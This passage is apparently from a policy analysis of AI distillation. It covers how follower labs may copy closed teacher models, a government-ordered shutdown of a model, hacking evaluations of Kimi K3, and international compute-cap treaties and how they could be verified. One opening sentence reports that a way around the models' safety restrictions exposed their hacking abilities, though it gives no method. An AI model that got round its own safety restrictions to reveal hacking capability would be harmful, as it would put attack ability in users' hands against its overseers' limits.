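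The government reportedly issued the order because a way around the models' safety restrictions exposed their hacking abilities. Distillation doesn't appear to have been the motive, but the order showed that a government can remove a closed teacher model within days.

The interruption probably explains the conflicting dates for Fable 5's public release, about 9 June and 1 July. If so, Moonshot would have had about three days before the interruption to collect Fable 5's answers for training Kimi K3. Three days could have been enough. Anthropic attributes 640,000 exchanges a day to Alibaba-affiliated accounts, and at that rate Moonshot could have collected about 1.9 million answers, more than twice the number of examples in R1's fine-tuning set. There is no public evidence that Moonshot collected Fable 5's answers.

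The shutdown of Fable was too short and too narrow to show how much followers depend on teachers. It lasted 19 days, Moonshot must have done most of K3's training before the shutdown began, and OpenAI and Google were still selling their models.

Mythos is a better test because Anthropic had released it only to approved American institutions. If followers depend heavily on teachers, their models should be weakest in the skills that only restricted models have. K3's results fit this prediction. K3 came within three points of Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's general index, but it did much worse at hacking in a joint assessment by British and American government evaluators, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. It gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in an average of 20. On a simulated company network, it completed the whole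 attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

There are other explanations. The evaluators had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so even ordinary customers couldn't have obtained the same results. Moonshot may have done less RL on hacking, or had less computing power for it. K3 also scored 32% on the exploit test, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model, so Moonshot made progress without lawful access to Mythos.

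Governments could cut off followers for longer only by persuading all the leading suppliers to withhold their models at the same time. That has become more feasible. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems, and a June 2026 executive order set up a process for reviewing frontier models before release.

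Withholding teachers could also increase the number of independent developers in the long run. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the June order with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, and that possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China pay for their own systems. Kevin Xu, writing in Interconnected, thinks China could fairly easily build the data industry it lacks if its labs needed one. He suggests that an American government intent on staying ahead might do better to let some distillation continue. A lab that relies on a teacher has less reason to learn to do without one. Xu also expects good researchers to surpass the teacher eventually, so allowing distillation would delay competitors more than stop them.

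### Agreements that cap training compute

Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give a figure. The strictest would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, another above 10²⁵, and the other two above 10²⁷.

If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of four, a student trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like an ordinary model trained with 4 × 10²⁴. Algorithmic progress has a similar effect, and *The Closing Window* cites estimates that it cuts the compute needed for a given capability by between 3 and 60 times a year. At those rates, a fourfold saving from distillation equals about four to 15 months of algorithmic progress. But a ban on new algorithms wouldn't prevent distillation, because the method is already public. *The Closing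 Window* discusses four ways in which compute caps could lose their effect (distributed training, better algorithms, new kinds of AI and failed limits on research) and doesn't list distillation separately.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest proposal. Developers would need approval for any training run above 10²² operations, and any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, it is the only one of the eight proposals that sets a numerical limit on post-training (the stages after pre-training). That limit is 10²³ operations.

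That limit would restrict RL much more than distillation. R1's reasoning training took about six times the permitted amount, while fine-tuning a model of that size on 800,000 examples takes about 2% of it. The chip limit would also leave room for distillation. The s1 team fine-tuned its 32B student in 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the most the agreement would allow outside monitored facilities. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could fine-tune the same student on a dataset the size of R1's in three days. The limits on research might make this illegal, but inspectors would have to find it without monitoring the chips. Scher writes that he knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight H100s.

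Supporters of a cap can reasonably reply that capping the largest training runs also limits the teacher models. Distillation passes on ability that another model already has, so if nobody may train a stronger teacher, followers will catch up with the best existing models and then have little left to copy.

They could still try to make progress by using each generation of models to teach the next. In the formula from Epoch AI's 2023 report, α is the share of a teacher's adjusted compute that its student can reuse. If every run is limited to C, repeated distillation brings adjusted compute closer and closer to:

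C / (1 − α)

With α at 0.3, the limit is about 1.4 times the cap, and with α at 0.5 it is twice the cap. A chain of permitted models would go far beyond the cap only if each student could reuse nearly everything from its teacher. The formula is simplified and leaves out algorithmic progress and what a student learns from its own RL, but it supports the reply.

Teacher models that already exist are a bigger problem. By mid-2025, at least 33 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times the strictest cap. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so new students could still be trained on their outputs after an agreement. This favours an early agreement, since each year of delay adds stronger teachers.

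The reply is also much weaker for the two proposals with a cap of 10²⁷. Both would regulate training above 10²⁵, so licensed developers could train teachers with up to 100 times as much compute as the largest unregulated student. If those developers sold access to their models, distillation would spread some of the models' capability to firms that aren't subject to inspection. Such an agreement would need rules about who can buy outputs as well as who can train.

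Proposals for checking compliance have begun to address distillation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on large pre-training runs, but warns that much of the danger will probably come from post-training and from running existing models. Scher goes further, suggesting that inspectors could review training data. An agreement might limit how much of that data models may write, which models may write it, or which subjects it may cover.

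A limit on which models may generate training data is the closest any of these proposals comes to regulating distillation directly. To enforce it, inspectors would have to confirm that a developer had given them the data it actually used, and Scher says the methods for this need more research. They would also have to recognise model-generated text, which is difficult when a developer has reworded it, and they could review only training on monitored chips.

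Scher also suggests testing models for gains in ability that permitted compute and known methods can't explain. Such tests could expose a heavily distilled model even if its developer had hidden the data, but they require access to the model.

Removing existing teacher models would be harder than preventing new ones. *The Closing Window* points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. To stop people from distilling models whose weights are already public, governments would have to control those small clusters too.
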